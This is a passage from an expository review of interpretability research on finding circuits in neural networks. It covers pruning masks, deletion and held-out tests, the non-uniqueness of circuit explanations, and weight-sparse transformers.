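| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | Classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | Classifier | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

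The mask scored 93% on parts of speech with BERT's layers and 88% in the control, which used random layers. The control score was high because we can tag many words correctly without looking at their context, so the 93% alone is not strong evidence about BERT's layers. Parsing depends much more on context, and its score fell by 33 points in the control.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is also worse than the classifier at learning a task from random weights, which is what we want from a probe. Their results clearly support this only for names in the fully random model. On parts of speech, the mask did slightly better than the classifier on both random models. But it learned much less than fine-tuning every weight of the fully random model, which reached 74% on parsing, compared with the mask's 40%. One reason may be that these masks delete whole neurons. Ferré and colleagues proved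 that a random two-layer network has to be far larger to contain a good subnetwork if we can delete only whole neurons.

The random-network control shows that the mask and output layer couldn't have learned the task as well from just any network of that shape. But the mask could plausibly still combine useful features from pretraining in a way that BERT itself never does, since BERT was trained to fill in missing words, not to label parts of speech.

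Another safeguard is to limit how much the mask can store. Cao and colleagues did this by making groups of weights share one mask entry. Their masks covered 72 weight matrices, each 768 by 768, so a mask with one entry per weight holds up to 42 million bits. Using one entry per neuron reduces this to about 55,000 bits, and using one per matrix reduces it to 72. Even the 72-bit mask scored well on parts of speech and parsing, while the classifier's scores dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits.

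A 72-bit mask is too small to encode a parser, so the parsing must come from BERT's weights and the output layer, which the 72 bits don't include. This limit makes the result more trustworthy but less informative about the mechanism, because such a coarse mask can only show which matrices matter.

Cao and colleagues also examined which layers held the remaining weights when they pruned as heavily as possible. The subnetwork for parts of speech was concentrated in the lowest layers, the one for parsing was higher, and the one for names was higher still. Subnetworks from the model with random layers were spread evenly. Earlier work with ordinary probes found the same order, so the masks themselves are less likely to have produced it.

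### A circuit for a nonsense task

A simple behaviour may take very few bits to specify, so even a small mask can create one that the network never learned. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tested this on small language models trained with Gao and colleagues' method. The models had learned to continue prompts such as "when Rita went home," with "she". The post describes a search for a subnetwork that instead answers "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one.

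There is no reason for the full model to do the nonsense task, but pruning found a subnetwork that did it with more than 95% accuracy, using only about 30 nodes (single neurons or channels). The real pronoun task needed about 10, so the nonsense task was only slightly harder. Specifying which 30 of 10,000 nodes to keep takes only about 290 bits.

A commenter on the post suggests how such a circuit can arise. Suppose three parts of a model add 4, −3 and −1 to the score for the word "when". The total is 0, so the full model doesn't favour the word. If we delete the last two parts, the score becomes 4. The first part is also in the full model, but the other two cancel its effect on the answer until we delete them.

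The commenter suggests testing a proposed circuit by keeping it and deleting different subsets of everything else, chosen at random or by an adversary. A circuit that really produces the behaviour should keep working whichever of the other parts are present. In the example, restoring the −3 cuts the score to 1, and restoring both parts returns it to 0.

### Deletion and held-out inputs

We can also delete the subnetwork from the full network and see whether the behaviour fails. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ran this test on networks that add two pairs of two-digit numbers, a + b and c + d, and keep only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units. They trained the networks on both sums, froze the weights and learned a mask for each sum.

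With only the mask for a + b applied, the networks were 100% accurate on that sum and 1% accurate on c + d. Csordás and colleagues then inverted the mask, so that it deleted the weights it had kept. In a feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20% on a + b but stayed at 94% on c + d. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. The networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights.

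The failure on a + b is weaker evidence of separate adders than the success on c + d. The inverted mask cuts the input connections for a and b, so the network would probably fail on that sum even if both sums shared an adder in the middle of the network. But if they had shared one, the network would have failed on c + d too. The two adders do the same job, but they aren't interchangeable as the network is wired, because each is necessary for its own inputs.

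When a network learned addition and multiplication using the same input and output units, the masks for the two operations overlapped more near the inputs and outputs than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. A feedforward network left with only its addition weights tended to add when given multiplication problems, while a recurrent network tended to give invalid answers. This suggests that the two operations were more entangled in the recurrent network.

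Testing a mask on held-out inputs provides a different check, because the mask may preserve correct answers only on the examples used to find it. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must turn into "JUMP JUMP". The networks learned from all kinds of command, but the researchers trained one mask on examples that included "jump" only by itself and other verbs in combinations. The masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump", which the full networks could handle. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for "JUMP".

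Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had no general rule for combining commands, because a mask that kept such a rule for other verbs should have kept it for "jump" too. They found a similar drop when they learned masks on easy mathematics problems and tested them on hard ones of the same type.

But the mask search could also have replaced a general rule with a shortcut. For example, the models in the LessWrong post completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always differed in gender in the examples used for pruning, so a subnetwork could choose either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second.

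The author ran the search 100 times from different random masks, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these subnetworks failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, but the full model got 81% of such sentences right. So these subnetworks used a shortcut that can't explain the full model's behaviour. Failure on held-out inputs shows that a mask doesn't reproduce the full network, but not whether the fault is in the network or in the search.

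The same doubt applies to Csordás and colleagues' work on image classifiers. They learned masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, and accuracy on that class dropped much more than on the others. When aeroplanes were left out, the masked network classified them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. This suggests that each class depends partly on weights of its own. But when a mask is trained without aeroplanes, suppressing that answer also lowers the loss, so some of the removed weights may have served other classes too.

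### Every explanation in a small network

In a very small network, we can try every mask instead of relying on a search method. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. In one network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

They then asked what each unit in a circuit was computing. An interpretation had to assign every unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activity. More than one gate often fits. Suppose a unit adds its inputs, A + B, so its output is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any output above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

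Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas for XOR:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)

They looked for units whose activity could represent the steps of each formula. In a perfect match, changing a step in the formula always affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching units in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

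As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, not counting networks where none were found. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because each gate then had fewer spare units. This reduction levelled off at about four gates.

These counts overstate how many separate mechanisms the network has for computing XOR. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, not only the minimal ones. Many of the interpretations also describe the same units doing the same arithmetic, as with the two thresholds for A + B. The result still shows that the usual tests can't single out one explanation.

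It also does not directly show what happens in large networks. Méloux and colleagues moved toward larger networks by studying one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They exhaustively searched its last few layers, which were small enough to allow this, and found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209.

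Méloux and colleagues suggest either giving up uniqueness and judging an explanation by whether it helps us predict or control the network, or tightening the criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough, because several can tie, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving parts out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

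The pragmatic response works less well when other people have to rely on the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' premise and examines the problems non-uniqueness causes when someone files a circuit as evidence instead of publishing it as research. It concludes that such evidence does not hold up when the analyst switches to an equally defensible method.

### Many circuits in language models

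Chen and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 search, penalizing reused connections, until they had 20 subnetworks that almost always chose the right name. The subnetworks had about 930 connections on average, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Even without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every subnetwork.

They argue from this that the task has no essential core. But the 11 shared connections were more than 90% accurate by themselves, and a set of three connections reached 86.7%. Deleting those three from the full model gave these results:

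| Core connections deleted | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | about 31% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single connection is necessary, but any two are necessary as a pair. With a pass mark of 80%, the three together are both sufficient and necessary. Chen and colleagues reply that this depends on how we define the task. The sentences come in two forms that differ in the order of the names. After banning all three connections, they still found small subnetworks that worked well when they searched for each form separately, but they couldn't get above 80% when they searched for both forms together.

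The theoretical explanation, as in the existence proofs for random networks, is that many different subsets of connections add up to nearly the same output. This explains why many circuits exist, but it doesn't require the model to use each of those subsets, so a search could find ones that play no separate role in the full model.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret similar results differently. They studied copying in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Given "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and ran three circuit searches in each band and three in a mixed sample, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

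The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but the tests suggest that the models used a shared mechanism for both. Connections found only in one frequency band's circuit also helped in the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping the models' internal activity between bands did not reliably harm performance. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, copying or recalling a memorized answer. The same tests found two mechanisms in these models.

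They also warn that many studies, when testing a selected part, keep all of its outgoing connections rather than only those the search chose. This shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The two groups' findings are more alike than their conclusions. Both found circuits that differ in most of their connections but share a small set that accounts for most of the circuits' function. Chen and colleagues emphasize the differences, partly because their search penalizes overlap. Kingetsu and colleagues instead rewarded overlap between their single-class subnetworks so that they could combine them into a smaller network. How much two masks share therefore depends partly on what the search rewards.

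Without such a penalty, overlap is often well above chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5% of connections for different versions of the same task and found average Jaccard similarities of 0.30 to 0.66, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. High overlap doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task.

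Yavuz avoided the search problem by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" In 28 of 32 cases, replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about the first step alone changed the answer to that step's answer, for example from "Paris" to "France". Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

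Changing the answer rarely required the whole group, and between one and eight neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The experiment shows which neurons can change the model's answer, but these may not be the ones that produce it.

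### Training a network to be sparse

Gao and colleagues instead made small transformers sparse while training them on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They then learned masks over the nodes for 20 simple tasks. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

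The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark comes next. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

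These circuits passed both the sufficiency and necessity tests, but the sufficiency test was fairly lenient because it fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value. A stricter test gives each outside node a value it takes on some other text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass, and acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by that standard.

The study's best evidence is a prediction about the unpruned model's errors. The circuit that counts nested brackets in a list averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake. A circuit that was only an artifact of the mask would be unlikely to predict a new error in the unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they count brackets in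 a similar way.

Even this sparse model had some redundancy, because two attention layers wrote nearly the same bracket signal to the same channel. To simplify the circuit, Gao and colleagues deleted the later copy and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. The finished circuit therefore doesn't show that the model had a second copy.

The LessWrong post confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it questions whether the circuits reflect what the full models do. In one case, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names once the nodes outside the circuit were deleted. In another, an attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the circuit. The post deleted nodes by setting them to zero, unlike Gao and colleagues, and acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. The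 circuit for the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of 10.

The tests of sufficiency and necessity establish very little for ordinary dense networks, because a dense model has many more spare connections than a sparse one through which a second mechanism could run. Sparse models are also hard to scale, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post by a member of the team, describes this extra computation as what it takes to know for certain that the interactions are sparse.

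Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with "bridges", which are maps that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. They trained a sparse model and the bridges together, using an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. A similar test with the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore responds to a similar signal, but it may compute it through many more connections.

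Later work suggests that sparse and dense models differ more in their weights than in their neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in sparse models have an understandable role, while far fewer do in dense ones. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the neurons of ordinary language models give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's activity into simpler features.
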